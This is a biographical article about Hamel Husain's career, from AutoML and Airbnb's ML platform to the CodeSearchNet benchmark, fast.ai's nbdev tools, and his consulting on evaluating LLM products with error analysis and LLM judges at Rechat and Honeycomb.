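# Hamel Husain's career, from machine learning at Airbnb and GitHub to LLM evals

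## Early data science work, Airbnb and code search at GitHub

Hamel Husain is a machine learning engineer best known for teaching software teams to test the AI products they build. He says he has worked in the field for more than 20 years, including at Airbnb and GitHub. Product teams mostly know him from AI Evals for Engineers and PMs (product managers), a course he co-teaches that has had over 5,000 students from more than 500 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to AI Engineer's speaker profile, *Hamel Husain*, the pitch is that teams should study how an application fails instead of relying on intuition about whether it works.

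A large language model (LLM) learns from large amounts of text to produce text or code in reply to a prompt. Husain uses "eval" to mean a test of whether a particular AI product does what its makers want. An assistant for estate agents needs a different eval from a tool that summarises contracts. A benchmark is a shared set of tasks that different research groups use to compare general-purpose models or methods.

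Before Husain became known for evals, his main research project at GitHub was a benchmark, CodeSearchNet. The method that did best on its more convenient test lost its lead when people judged the search results.

### Before GitHub

In *AutoML, Literate Programming, and Data Tooling Cargo Cults* (2022), an episode of the podcast Vanishing Gradients, Husain talked about data science in 2005 and early consulting for the shoe company Crocs, for restaurants and for casinos in Las Vegas. From 2011 to 2015 he was Vice President, Applied Analytics, at the consulting firm AlixPartners. In AlixPartners' *Meet Hamel Husain*, he said the job gave him first-hand experience of companies in difficult technical and organizational situations. He also spent time in law school before recommitting to data science, as discussed in *Open-Sourcing Data*, an episode of the podcast The Accidental Engineer.

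After AlixPartners, Husain joined DataRobot, which sells automated machine learning (AutoML) software. AutoML automates repetitive steps in building a model, such as trying many algorithms and settings. Husain helped build these tools, according to O'Reilly's speaker biography *Hamel Husain* (2019). He explained how the product works in *Hamel Husain*, a podcast interview by the machine learning software company Weights & Biases. The customer supplies a prepared dataset and chooses which column to predict. The software transforms the other columns in standard ways, fits and tunes many open-source algorithms, and ranks the results on a leaderboard with many diagnostics. Top competitors from Kaggle, a machine learning contest site, wrote their winning techniques into the software as recipes.

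At Airbnb, Husain worked on growth marketing. He had expected Silicon Valley's machine learning tools to be more advanced, he said in TWIML's *Exploring the FastAI Tooling Ecosystem with Hamel Husain* (2021), and he ended up helping to build some foundational pieces of Bighead, Airbnb's internal machine learning platform. In *Bighead*, a slide deck from Airbnb's infrastructure team, Andrew Hoh separated difficulties inherent to machine learning, like choosing a model, from incidental ones, like connecting to the company's data warehouse. The platform included a notebook service, a system for real-time predictions and a data management layer, according to TWIML's *Bighead*. Husain's exact share of the work is unclear.

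In May 2017 Husain published an article about this period, *Automated Machine Learning — A Paradigm Shift That Accelerates Data Scientist Productivity @ Airbnb*, and he repeated its argument in the interview with Weights & Biases. Data scientists tended to dismiss AutoML because it couldn't replace them, since anyone with domain knowledge could build a better model by hand. Husain agreed that it wouldn't replace them, because someone still has to prepare the data and often build the custom model afterwards. But he thought AutoML could take over much of the routine exploration of a dataset, as well as the weak first baseline, such as an average or a linear regression chosen because it is easy. Even data scientists who discarded every model it produced could get a stronger baseline to beat and correct some of their assumptions. For example, people would tell him that random forests, a common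 type of model, didn't work on their data, and sometimes the software showed that they did.

### CodeSearchNet

Husain worked at GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, from 2017 to 2022, according to *Open Source*, a list of his projects. During that time he joined the work on nbdev, a tool for writing software in notebooks. His main research at GitHub was on search.

GitHub's search matched keywords, so programmers had to guess which words appeared in the code they wanted. Semantic search is meant to find code by what it does. In an example from GitHub's *Towards Natural Language Semantic Code Search* (2018), the query "ping REST api and return results" returned reasonable code that contained none of the words "ping", "REST" or "api". The method uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to text or code so that similar meanings get similar numbers. The GitHub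 team trained one model to predict a Python function's docstring, the comment describing what the function does, from its code, and another on short phrases. They then adjusted the first model until each function's numbers were close to those of its description. The system converts a query into numbers and looks up the nearest functions.

The team struggled to tell whether any of this was good. The 2018 post listed evaluating the phrase embeddings among the most challenging parts of the exercise, and in the meantime the team checked by eye whether similar phrases came out close together. A year later, GitHub's *Introducing the CodeSearchNet challenge* said the team had started to improve code search with machine learning and "quickly realized that we were unable to measure our progress". Code search had no standard dataset, while researchers working on ordinary language shared a benchmark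 called GLUE.

The search project then stopped partway through. Husain told Weights & Biases that this happened "for various reasons", without elaborating, and that the team decided to release its data and results so that others could continue the work. *CodeSearchNet Challenge* (2019) presents them. Husain wrote the paper with Ho-Hsiang Wu and Tiferet Gazit at GitHub, and Miltiadis Allamanis and Marc Brockschmidt at Microsoft Research.

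#### Comments as stand-ins for searches

Training a neural network on this task takes millions of examples, and having experts label that many search results would have been too expensive, so the team used code and comments that programmers had already written. It gathered 6,452,446 functions in Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Ruby, from public projects that at least one other project used and whose licences allowed redistribution. A little over 2 million of the functions came with documentation. For each of these, the comment stands in for a search query and the function is treated as the right answer.

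To make comments look more like queries, the team kept only the first paragraph of each. It dropped comments of fewer than three tokens (roughly, words), functions of fewer than three lines, anything with "test" in its name, and near-duplicates. Husain and colleagues acknowledged that the data was still noisy. Programmers often write a comment and its function together and use the same words in both, but other people searching for that function won't necessarily use those words. Some comments were also out of date, and some weren't in English.

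#### The human ratings

For the benchmark itself, the team wanted real searches, so it combined common queries from Microsoft's Bing that had often led people to code with queries from an existing collection called StaQC. It removed queries that were just function names, which left 99. The team then used its own models and Elasticsearch, a standard keyword search engine, to find 10 likely results for each query in each language. Volunteers with software, data science and research jobs rated results in the languages they knew well, from 0 ("totally irrelevant") to 3 ("exact match").

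They produced 4,026 ratings. There were 5,940 candidate pairs, from 99 queries with ten results in each of six languages, and at most 3,135 of them received ratings, because 891 pairs got more than one. Python accounts for 2,089 of the ratings and Go for 166, fewer than two per query.

The 891 repeats show how far the raters agreed. Husain and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

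kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance, so two people who agree on 70% of items, where chance would give 40%, have a kappa of 0.5. The team used a version that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 0 against a 3 counts nine times as much as a 0 against a 1. Their kappa was 0.47, meaning the raters' weighted disagreement was a bit over half of what chance would have produced. Husain and colleagues called the agreement moderate, and about what they expected from such an open-ended task.

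Raters described some of the difficulties in their notes. One query was about determining whether a string is a valid word, and "valid" could mean several things. Some raters marked down code that worked but was slow, insecure or hard to read. Others weren't sure how to rate a function that made sense only alongside the rest of its project. Searches also returned wrong results, such as a function that converted a string to an integer when the query was for the reverse.

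#### What the scores showed

The team trained several baseline models for other researchers to beat. Each learned to place a comment's embedding near that of its own function and away from those of other functions. The models differed in how they turned a sequence of words into numbers. A bag of words gives each word its own embedding and combines them, ignoring word order. Self-attention, the mechanism behind today's LLMs, accounts for how each word relates to all the others. The team also tried a convolutional network, a recurrent network, and a hybrid that used self-attention for the text and a bag of words for the code.

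In the convenient test, a model received a comment and had to pick out the matching function from among 999 wrong ones. The score was mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average over all queries of one divided by the correct answer's rank. If the correct answers to three queries come 1st, 2nd and 4th, the score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or about 0.58. Dropping from first to second place lowers the score far more than dropping from ninth to tenth.

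For the human-rated queries, the team used normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). A method earns credit for each relevant result, more for a higher rating and more for a place near the top, and the total is then divided by what the ideal ordering would have earned. A perfect ranking gets 1. The team computed it once over only the functions that people had rated and once over the whole corpus. These are the scores from Husain and colleagues, with averages across the six languages for the human-rated queries:

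| Method | Matching comments to functions (MRR, overall) | Human-rated queries, rated functions only (NDCG) | Human-rated queries, whole corpus (NDCG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | 0.70 | 0.493 | 0.240 |
| Hybrid | 0.65 | 0.566 | 0.333 |
| Convolutional network | 0.62 | 0.404 | 0.165 |
| Bag of words | 0.62 | 0.574 | 0.340 |
| Recurrent network | 0.43 | 0.145 | 0.046 |
| Elasticsearch | not reported | 0.337 | 0.205 |

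Self-attention clearly scores best on the comments, but the bag of words, the simplest neural model, has the best average on the human-rated queries. Choosing a search engine by comment scores alone would therefore have meant choosing the wrong one. The contrast is even sharper for the convolutional network, which was level with the bag of words on comments but far below it on the rated queries.

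The gap between the bag of words and the hybrid (0.574 against 0.566) is too small to mean much with ratings this sparse, and on the rated functions the hybrid was slightly ahead in three of the six languages. The gap between the bag of words and pure self-attention is more reliable, because it runs in the same direction in every language and on both versions of the score.

Husain and colleagues attributed the reversal to keyword matching, which seems to matter a great deal in search and is something a bag of words does well. Elasticsearch, with default settings and no training, beat two of the five neural models on the whole corpus. Following earlier researchers, they also thought that comments were a poor match for the real task. A model with more capacity may learn the peculiarities of comments without getting better at search, though the experiment didn't test this directly.

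The human-rated test has its own bias, because the baselines helped choose which functions people rated. A new and better search tool might return good functions that nobody had rated and get no credit for them. Husain and his colleagues reported the two NDCG scores separately for this reason. They also thanked Rok Novosel, a participant in the challenge, for finding an indexing bug that had significantly affected their evaluation results.

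Husain also told Weights & Biases that the benchmark didn't simulate what GitHub needed, which was search within a narrower body of code. Bing queries are mostly people asking the whole internet how to do something, and he considered that problem solved. "We did whatever we could in the time we had," he said.

### The Copilot question

Accounts vary on Husain's connection to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. The most careful is on the front page of his own site, where he mentions "early LLM research used by OpenAI for code understanding" but not Copilot. In his list of open-source projects, he calls CodeSearchNet "a big part of the inspiration" for GitHub's later work on Copilot. A podcast introduction from Vanishing Gradients describes CodeSearchNet as a large language model and a precursor to Copilot. AI Council's conference biography, *Hamel Husain*, says he contributed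 to Copilot itself.

CodeSearchNet is a dataset and a benchmark with some modest baseline models, so the podcast introduction is wrong on that point. Even calling it "early LLM research" is generous, because in 2019 Husain and his co-authors listed pretraining, which LLMs depend on, as something for others to try on code search.

OpenAI used CodeSearchNet to evaluate the code search models it announced in *Introducing text and code embeddings* (2022). The accompanying paper, *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues, 2022), called CodeSearchNet a commonly used benchmark and reported a 20.8% relative improvement over the previous best result. OpenAI's training method also resembles the earlier work in pairing each function with its docstring, though the paper describes the source of the pairs only as open-source code. The company Nomic later cited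 CodeSearchNet results to promote a code search model with 7 billion parameters.

All of this came after Copilot, however. OpenAI had described the model behind Copilot the year before, when Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They cited CodeSearchNet as one of the large datasets containing code that had spurred progress in getting machines to write programs. But they trained Codex on a separate collection, 159 GB of Python files gathered from 54 million GitHub repositories in May 2020. They tested it on 164 handwritten programming problems by running the code it produced. Husain was not a co-author, and they did not thank him in the paper.

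GitHub's own history of Copilot (GitHub, 2023) doesn't support the stronger claims. It begins with OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in June 2020 and draws on interviews with several of the engineers involved, but mentions neither Husain nor CodeSearchNet. One of those engineers, Albert Ziegler, recalled that before GPT-3, someone would ask every six months or so whether the company should attempt general-purpose code generation, and the answer was always that the models weren't good enough.

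People at GitHub were discussing the idea around the time Husain's team was pairing code with plain English, and CodeSearchNet may well have contributed to it, but the only source for that is Husain himself. OpenAI's use of CodeSearchNet as a test is well documented. Neither GitHub's history nor the Codex paper supports the claim that Husain contributed directly to Copilot.

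## nbdev and the other fast.ai tools

While at GitHub, Husain also began working on open-source software with fast.ai, an organisation that teaches deep learning and tries to make it accessible to as many people as possible. Its best-known teacher, Jeremy Howard, wanted to write whole programs in notebooks. A notebook is a document, usually made in an application called Jupyter, that mixes runnable code, its output and written explanation. Data scientists like notebooks for experiments because they can run a few lines, look at the result and try again. They usually switch to an ordinary text editor to write software for other people to install.

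Howard and his colleague Sylvain Gugger created nbdev so that programmers could keep working in the notebook. In *nbdev* (December 2019), Howard announced the tool and thanked Husain for ideas about GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running tasks automatically. Husain wrote in *Why I Stopped Using nbdev* (2026) that he joined the project in 2020. By November 2026 he had made 529 of its 1,819 commits (recorded changes), second only to Howard's 925, according to Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects.

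### How nbdev works

Python programmers usually keep code, tests and documentation in separate places. To put an example in the documentation, they paste in the code and its output by hand, and they have to remember to update both when the code changes. *Why nbdev*, the project's own case for the tool, lists this manual copying among the problems that led to nbdev. With nbdev, the programmer writes code, tests and documentation in one notebook and generates the code files and documentation pages from it.

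The project's first tutorial, *A step by step guide*, does this with a function that greets someone. A line at the top of the notebook gives the name of the Python file to generate, in this case `core`. Further down, one cell (a block of the notebook) holds the function:

```python
#|export
def say_hello(to):
    "Say hello to somebody"
    return f'Hello {to}!'
```

The first line marks the cell for export. In the next cell the programmer tries the function with `say_hello("Sylvain")`, and the notebook displays "Hello Sylvain!" underneath. Another cell holds a test, which stops with an error if the greeting is wrong:

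```python
assert say_hello("Jeremy")=="Hello Jeremy!"
```

The programmer then runs a few commands, which *Getting Started* lists under their current names. `nbdev-export` copies the marked cell into `core.py` and leaves out the example and the test. `nbdev-docs` builds a website that shows the function's name, argument and description, followed by the example with its real output.

`nbdev-test` runs the notebook from start to finish and treats every code cell as a test unless the programmer marks it otherwise, so the example also fails if it produces an error. If someone changed "Hello" to "Goodbye", the example would still run, and only the assertion would fail. *Notebook Best Practices* therefore suggests turning examples into assertions where they stay readable.

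When the programmer uploads the project, GitHub Actions runs the tests again and checks that `core.py` still matches the notebook. The programmer can also edit `core.py` directly and copy the change back to the notebook with `nbdev-update`. The function exists in both files, so anyone who changes it has to know which one they are editing.

Howard traced the approach to Donald Knuth's literate programming of 1983, which treats a program as something for people to read. He wrote that nbdev made its creators two to three times as productive. In their 2022 post *nbdev+Quarto*, Husain and Howard put the increase at "300% or more". Neither post describes any measurement, so these figures mostly reflect the developers' enthusiasm for nbdev.

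### What Husain built

Husain's own project from 2020 was fastpages, a free blogging system for people who work in notebooks. Husain and Howard (2020) promised in *introducing fastpages* that setup would take about three minutes and require no technical knowledge. When a writer saved a notebook, Word document or text file in the right folder, GitHub Actions used nbdev to convert it into a blog post. Readers could expand hidden code and use interactive charts. By 2024 the project had about 3,500 stars on GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms.

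He had a smaller part in ghapi, which lets people control GitHub from Python, for example to reply to every proposed change to a project. *Learn about ghapi, a new third-party Python client for the GitHub API*, by Howard and Husain, lists Howard as lead developer and Husain as a contributor. Many such libraries contain separate code for each operation, and an experimental one in Go needed nearly 20,000 lines for a single group of operations. ghapi creates its functions when it runs, using GitHub's machine-readable catalogue, so the whole package came to about 40 kB. It is still in development, with a second version in July 2026, according to the project page, *ghapi*.

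Husain also contributed to fastcore, a library that extends Python in ways that suit notebooks. Python programmers normally write a class, which bundles data with the functions that act on it, as one block. With fastcore they can add those functions one at a time in separate cells, and explain and test each one where they define it. Husain described nbdev and fastcore together as a dialect of Python, comparing it to TypeScript, which extends JavaScript. He encouraged people to try a new way of programming and not hold too rigidly to existing ones.

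By 2022 fast.ai had separate tools for blogs, books and documentation. Husain worked with Howard and Wasim Lorgat and helped lead a complete rewrite of nbdev that brought these together. The new version relied on Quarto, a publishing system from RStudio (now Posit) that turns notebooks into websites, PDFs, slides and other formats. RStudio's chief executive, JJ Allaire, added features to Quarto specifically for nbdev. Programmers could also use the new nbdev to document software they had written without it. Lorgat also worked on fastcore and on execnb, a new program for running notebooks quickly. The last change to fastpages came in November 2022, and its repository is now archived.

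Husain and Howard announced the rewrite in July 2022 with quotes they had chosen from people at four companies that had tried nbdev: Netflix, Lyft, Outerbounds and Transform. Outerbounds was Husain's employer at the time. Three of the four quotes praised nbdev for writing documentation. The fourth, from Erik Gaasedelen of Lyft, described using it to build software in production. In a 2022 talk published by Posit, Husain said Gaasedelen got "a lot of skeptical looks" when he told people that the source code was notebooks.

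### The company that didn't happen

Husain had moved from GitHub to Outerbounds in January 2022 as Head of ML and Data Science, where he built tools around Metaflow, a system for machine learning projects. According to a copy of his professional profile on StackForce, he left in August to explore commercial opportunities with nbdev and fast.ai's deep learning library. He became an entrepreneur-in-residence at fast.ai.

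It's less clear when the residency ended. A speaker page for PyData Seattle, held in April 2023, still listed him at fast.ai, building tools like nbdev. He says he had already cut back to consulting shortly before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, though he also dates his work on nbdev from 2020 to 2023. The conference page was probably a little out of date.

In *On commercializing nbdev* (May 2023), Husain explained why nbdev did not become a company. He had interviewed developers from different backgrounds, and all of them had trouble persuading other engineers to use it. Many companies had already built their processes around existing Python projects, so a second way of working could do more harm than good.

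Notebooks also made it hard for engineers to work together. A notebook file stores outputs and other data alongside the code, which clutters the record of changes and creates conflicts when two people edit the same file. nbdev removed much of this clutter. But engineers also review each other's changes before accepting them, and Husain thought this was impractical for notebooks on GitHub without ReviewNB, a paid tool Howard had recommended in the original announcement. Husain's interviewees had to get ReviewNB as well as nbdev through their company's security, compliance and legal checks before anyone could try nbdev.

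Husain initially saw these problems as business opportunities. He, Howard and Lorgat settled on "WordPress for developers", a website where people could create and share nbdev projects without installing anything. This would have made nbdev easier to try, but mainly for people starting their own projects. It wouldn't have done much for an engineer whose colleagues already had a codebase and a way of reviewing it. Husain admitted in a footnote that he wouldn't have wanted to use the site himself, because he couldn't picture hosting his code anywhere but GitHub or GitLab.

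Around the same time, the image generator Stable Diffusion set off a wave of interest in generative AI. Teaching deep learning was fast.ai's main purpose, so Howard focused entirely on a course about Stable Diffusion. The group tried to combine nbdev, AI research and earning money by offering consulting on everything related to fast.ai. Husain burned out several times and dropped everything except the consulting. He later blamed the burnout on trying to do too many things at once. After ChatGPT came out, his clients all wanted help with language models, and that work became his next career.

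He had been attracted to starting a business with people he liked, but he learned that he also had to believe strongly in the business, and he had never managed to. He felt that his professional reputation had become too tied to fast.ai and Howard, and he wanted to build his own. He still suspected that he wasn't completely finished with nbdev.

### Why he stopped using it

In January 2026, Husain announced that he had stopped using nbdev, after making hundreds of projects and putting in thousands of hours with it. His main reason was that AI coding tools, trained on vast amounts of conventional code, worked poorly with nbdev. They had difficulty determining whether to edit the notebook or the Python file generated from it.

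If an AI tool fixes the greeting function, `say_hello`, in `core.py` and nobody copies the change back to the notebook, the next export overwrites the fix with the old version. A programmer who knows nbdev can avoid this, but has to keep watching for it. Husain wrote that it felt like "fighting the AI instead of working with it".

His other main argument was that an unusual tool cuts a programmer off from more colleagues than it used to, because developers increasingly work outside their specialties and product managers build prototypes. He thought that whatever makes it hard to collaborate with humans tends to make it hard to collaborate with AI too. He contrasted nbdev with Cursor, an AI code editor that he thought had won because it felt familiar and let people change their habits slowly.

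He had also stopped believing that keeping code and documentation together, one of nbdev's main selling points, led to better documentation. He thought many nbdev projects had too little of it. He concluded that good documentation comes from effort, and that AI could now explain an undocumented codebase or help maintain separate documentation. He kept using notebooks for data analysis and machine learning.

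Husain was drawing on his own experience, and he didn't test whether AI tools make mistakes more often in nbdev projects than in ordinary ones. But he named several leading maintainers and heavy users who had made similar moves, including Lorgat and nbdev's co-creator, Gugger. His argument about AI tools' mistakes could soon be outdated, since it describes the tools of January 2026. His argument about colleagues seems more likely to last, because his interviewees had told him much the same thing before ChatGPT.

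One user who read the essay stuck with nbdev. In *Nbdev & jupytext*, a post on the fast.ai forum, they agreed that notebooks might not be the best fit for generating large amounts of code with AI, but still loved nbdev. They had got GitHub Copilot to work well with it after some effort, and recommended Jupytext, a tool that pairs a notebook with a plain Python file and keeps the two in sync. The AI edits the plain file while the programmer keeps working in the notebook. This should help because AI tools handle plain code better than the notebook format. But nbdev still generates its own `core.py`, so there are two Python files and the AI has to edit the right one.

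### nbdev without Husain

nbdev now belongs to Answer.AI, a research lab that Howard co-founded. Version 3 came out the same month as Husain's essay. By November 2026 the package had reached version 3.3.28, and its page on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, listed a new command for comparing two versions of a notebook cell by cell. The command partly addresses the reviewing problem from 2023, but it doesn't change how notebooks appear on GitHub's website, where many teams review changes.

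Ecosyste.ms counted about 64,000 downloads of nbdev in a month and 126 other packages that depend on it. Downloads include automatic installations, so nbdev probably has far fewer users. The project also depends heavily on one contributor, presumably Howard, who made about 93% of the 302 commits in the past year, judging by Ecosyste.ms's figures.

By early December 2026, nbdev's home page carried the heading *nbdev is now fastship* and directed people to the new tool, keeping the documentation for version 3 as an archive. In January, Answer.AI's page for *fastship* had described a small set of release tools for Python projects without notebooks. *fastship* now supports notebooks as well as ordinary Python files and projects in other languages such as Rust, so programmers can use Howard's main tool without opening a notebook. *fastship 0.1.12* (Howard, 2026) still lists nbdev as a required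 component and uses it for several steps in notebook projects.

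## Parlance Labs and the turn to evaluating LLM products

Husain's consulting began as a service called fast.ai partners, and he continued it after stepping away from nbdev. His clients then turned to language models because of ChatGPT, and by May 2023 he was working only on getting those models into real products.

This work became Parlance Labs. Husain probably adopted the name between May 2023, when he didn't use it in his account, and March 2024, by which time he was giving readers a Parlance Labs email address. AI Engineer's *Parlance Labs* describes him as the founder but gives no date.

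Parlance Labs' *Team* page lists nine people, some with ties to Husain's earlier employers. Dan Becker and Zach Deane-Mayer had worked at DataRobot, and John Berryman had worked on code search and Copilot at GitHub. The others included Jeremy Lewi, who created the machine learning platform Kubeflow, the consultant Jason Liu, and Shreya Shankar, a researcher who later taught the evals course with Husain. Husain still called himself an independent consultant in March 2024, so the firm may have been more of a network than a company with staff.

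Parlance Labs' *Applied AI Consulting* listed three months of advice at $183,600. For $975,000, the consultants would also write code, build evals and fine-tune models, which means training them further on examples of the desired output. If a client felt the work hadn't met the agreed goals, the firm promised to try again, and to give a full refund if the client still felt that way. By April 2026, Husain and Shankar were offering eight-week projects devoted to evals, starting at $178,500, according to *Consulting Services*.

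### Lucy, the real-estate assistant

Husain has described Rechat, which makes software for estate agents, in more detail than any other client. Its AI assistant, Lucy, takes typed requests to find listings, add contacts or send emails. Sedgh and Husain (2024) presented the project together in *How to construct domain-specific LLM evaluation systems*. Emil Sedgh, Rechat's chief technology officer, said the first prototype was very slow and made mistakes all the time, but was beautiful when it worked.

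The team had no good way to improve Lucy. After each change they tried a few requests and judged by feel whether it was better, but they couldn't tell if it worked 60% of the time or 80%. A new prompt that helped with one task was likely to break another. Husain (2024) added in *Your AI Product Needs Evals* that the prompts had become long and unwieldy as the team tried to cover more unusual cases. Husain's search team at GitHub had been stuck in a similar way because it couldn't measure the system it was changing.

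The first step in fixing this was to read traces. A trace is the full record of one run of an AI product, including the user's messages, the model's replies and any tool calls, such as a search of the listings database. Rechat recorded its traces with LangSmith, a commercial tool that Husain recommended in the post. LangSmith's maker, LangChain, is on Parlance Labs' client list, which he didn't mention there.

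When the team saw a failure that a simple rule could catch, they wrote an assertion for it, as programmers do for ordinary software. For example, every record in Rechat's database has an identifier called a UUID, which means nothing to an estate agent. The prompt told the model to leave these out of its replies, but an instruction in a prompt is no guarantee. A reply like this one, made up for illustration, would be a failure:

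```
I've added Susan Brown (7c9e6679-7425-40de-944b-e07fc1f90ae7).
```

Every UUID has groups of 8, 4, 4, 4 and 12 characters, separated by hyphens, and each character is a digit or a letter from a to f. Rechat's test first removes any text inside double curly braces, presumably because the software uses that text itself and doesn't show it to the user. The test then fails if anything in the rest of the reply matches the UUID pattern. It doesn't need a human or a second model to judge the reply, so the team could run it after every change at almost no cost.

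Other tests covered particular features. For the listing finder, the team wrote one request that should return a single property, one that should return several and one that should return none, then checked the number of results. Rechat built up hundreds of tests like these. Ordinary software usually has to pass all its tests, but Husain didn't think an AI product did. He saw the acceptable number of failures as a product decision.

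Tests also need requests to run on, and a new product has few users to supply them. Rechat asked an LLM to write 50 instructions that an estate agent might give for adding a contact, each with a follow-up question about the same person. One pair consisted of an instruction to add Emily Johnson with a phone number, an email address and a company, followed by a request for her phone number. The test ran both requests through Lucy and failed if the database didn't return exactly one contact.

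That check alone would miss a contact saved with the wrong phone number. *AI Evals*, a long set of questions and answers on Husain's website, hamel.dev, now describes a stricter version that also checks whether the record contains the requested details.

*A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) describes how the team tried to test more of Lucy's work. They listed four features, four situations (such as several matching properties, or none) and four kinds of customer, including investors and first-time buyers, which gave 64 combinations. They also kept a test database of listings chosen to produce the edge cases, because a request meant to find nothing doesn't test that case if a listing matches it.

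Rechat ran the tests on its existing continuous integration system, which automatically tests new code. It sent the results to Metabase, the analytics software it already used, so the team could see whether a particular error became less common after they tried to fix it. Husain advised starting with the tools a company already has, since a team that hasn't done the work by hand can't tell which products would help.

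He made an exception for the screen for reviewing traces. Reviewers had to check the trace log, the customer database and other places to work out what Lucy had done, and Husain thought they would stop reviewing if it was that much trouble. The team built its own web page with Shiny for Python, a tool for making simple web applications. The page showed which feature and situation each trace belonged to and whether the request came from a real user, and it linked to the relevant records. Reviewers could also correct Lucy's final reply, and the team used the corrected replies for fine-tuning.

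Sedgh said the success rate then rose rapidly, and that the project had seemed impossible without the evals. Neither he nor Husain gave the rate before or after. Sedgh said Rechat couldn't get everything it wanted from prompts, even with newer models, and needed fine-tuning for the hardest requests. One such request was for Lucy to find listings, make a website and an Instagram post for the most expensive, email the results and set up a follow-up task. He estimated that this would take a less technical agent a couple of hours by hand and about a minute with Lucy.

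The evals supplied much of the data for fine-tuning, so they probably contributed to that part of the improvement too. But the model and the prompts were changing at the same time, and nobody built a version of Lucy without evals for comparison.

### Error analysis

Husain came to treat reading traces as the most important part of the work. He calls the systematic version error analysis, which means noting what went wrong in each trace and grouping the notes into types of failure that the team can count. It was the sixth of seven steps in his October 2024 guide, although an expert would already have reviewed examples in an earlier step. The advice on hamel.dev is now for teams to start with it.

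Husain and Shankar now advise gathering about 100 varied traces and writing free-form notes on at least 30 of them before accepting any suggestions from an AI. Reviewers can note just the first failure in each trace, because it often causes the later ones. They stop when more traces reveal no new types of failure. Husain and Shankar also advise against writing detailed grading rules beforehand, since people often work out what they want only after seeing some of the output.

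The team at Nurture Boss, which makes an AI assistant for apartment managers, made notes on dozens of conversations, and an LLM helped sort the notes into categories. Three categories accounted for over 60% of the problems. One involved dates, which the assistant usually got wrong when someone asked for a tour "two weeks from now". Husain reported that the team wrote tests for these requests and raised the success rate from 33% to 95%.

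That's a large improvement, but he didn't say how many requests it was based on. The team also seems to have measured it with the same tests it used to fix the problem, so the success rate for new requests may have been lower. In a testimonial published by Parlance Labs, Nurture Boss's founder, Jacob Carter, said error rates had fallen by over 60% in areas like date handling. A drop from 67% to 5% is 62 percentage points, so this is probably the same result and not separate confirmation.

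### The judge at Honeycomb

Honeycomb sells software that helps engineers diagnose problems in their computer systems. Its Query Assistant, launched in May 2023, turns plain-English questions into database queries. Phillip Carter, its product manager, discussed it alongside Husain on *AI and Otel*, an episode of the podcast o11ycast.

At first, Carter's team measured only whether the query would run. They grouped the requests, outputs and error messages in a table, and he could see the main types of failure within about three minutes. A common failure was a query that tried to count the distinct values in two columns, when Honeycomb allowed only one. The team fixed this without a better prompt, by adding code that kept the first column that didn't contain text. They also logged how often the code made this correction.

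A query can run and still be a bad answer, though. hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, which Husain first published in October 2024 as *Creating a LLM-as-a-Judge That Drives Business Results*, gives the example of someone asking for the slowest trace. The assistant's query looked up the longest duration but didn't group the results by trace, so it would show how the longest duration changed over time, not which trace was slowest.

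Husain and Carter wanted to catch mistakes like this while exploring whether to fine-tune a model for Query Assistant, so they used an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade an AI product's output. Carter, as the expert, marked queries as good or bad and wrote a critique explaining each decision. Husain put some of these examples into the judge's prompt, along with guidelines and a description of Honeycomb's query language. The judge had to write its own critique before giving a verdict.

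Every few days, Husain sent Carter a spreadsheet of 25 to 50 queries with the judge's critiques and verdicts. Carter added his own, which Husain used to revise the prompt. After three rounds, the judge and Carter agreed more than 90% of the time.

About half of the queries were bad, so a judge that gave every query the same verdict would have agreed with Carter about half the time. On the kappa scale, which corrects for chance, 90% agreement here is about 0.8. The people who rated code for CodeSearchNet reached 0.47, although they had four grades instead of two.

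The result is still uncertain. If the last spreadsheet had 50 queries and the two agreed on 45, the judge's true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. Carter could also see the judge's reasoning, which he said made him realise he had been inconsistent about some difficult cases. That may well have made him a better grader, but some of the agreement could have come from his grades shifting towards the judge's.

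Agreement is also a poor measure when failures are rare, as Husain warned in both the guide and the post about Lucy. If 10 of 100 traces are failures and a judge passes all 100, it agrees with the expert 90% of the time but catches none of the failures. A second judge that caught 8 of the 10 failures and wrongly flagged 9 of the 90 good traces would be far more useful, but it would agree with the expert only 89% of the time.

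hamel.dev now recommends tracking two numbers: the share of failures that the judge catches and the share of good outputs that it passes. For the first judge these are 0% and 100%, and for the second they are 80% and 90%. Husain and Shankar also suggest collecting 100 to 200 graded examples for each type of failure, and keeping some aside for a final test after the prompt is finished. Husain didn't report a final test like this for the Honeycomb judge.

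In the guide, he called the judge a "hack" for getting people to look carefully at their data, and he didn't think it was the most valuable part of the process.

### The clients' accounts

Honeycomb's *So We Shipped an AI Product. Did it Work?* (2023) is the most useful account from a client, because Honeycomb published it on its own site and included disappointing results. Among new teams that used Query Assistant, 26.5% were still writing queries by hand in the sixth week, compared with 4.5% of those that didn't use it. Honeycomb described this link only as a correlation, though it hoped the assistant was teaching people to write queries. Keen teams were probably more likely both to try the assistant and to keep using Honeycomb. Only 39% of active teams on the free plan had used the assistant, fewer than the company wanted.

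Honeycomb didn't mention Husain or an LLM judge in that article, so it's hard to judge his contribution from the figures. But in a testimonial for Parlance Labs, Carter called Husain and Lewi crucial to Honeycomb's success with AI, especially in the early days.

In the article, Husain also takes a different view of testing from Honeycomb, which argued that LLMs are too unpredictable to unit test in the traditional sense and that companies should release early and monitor real use. Husain wanted teams to write unit tests first. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Rechat's tests checked for specific mistakes rather than particular wording, and both companies relied on studying records of what users asked and what the model did. But Honeycomb could release an experimental feature to existing customers and learn from them within a day. A company with no users yet would have a greater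 need for made-up requests like Rechat's.

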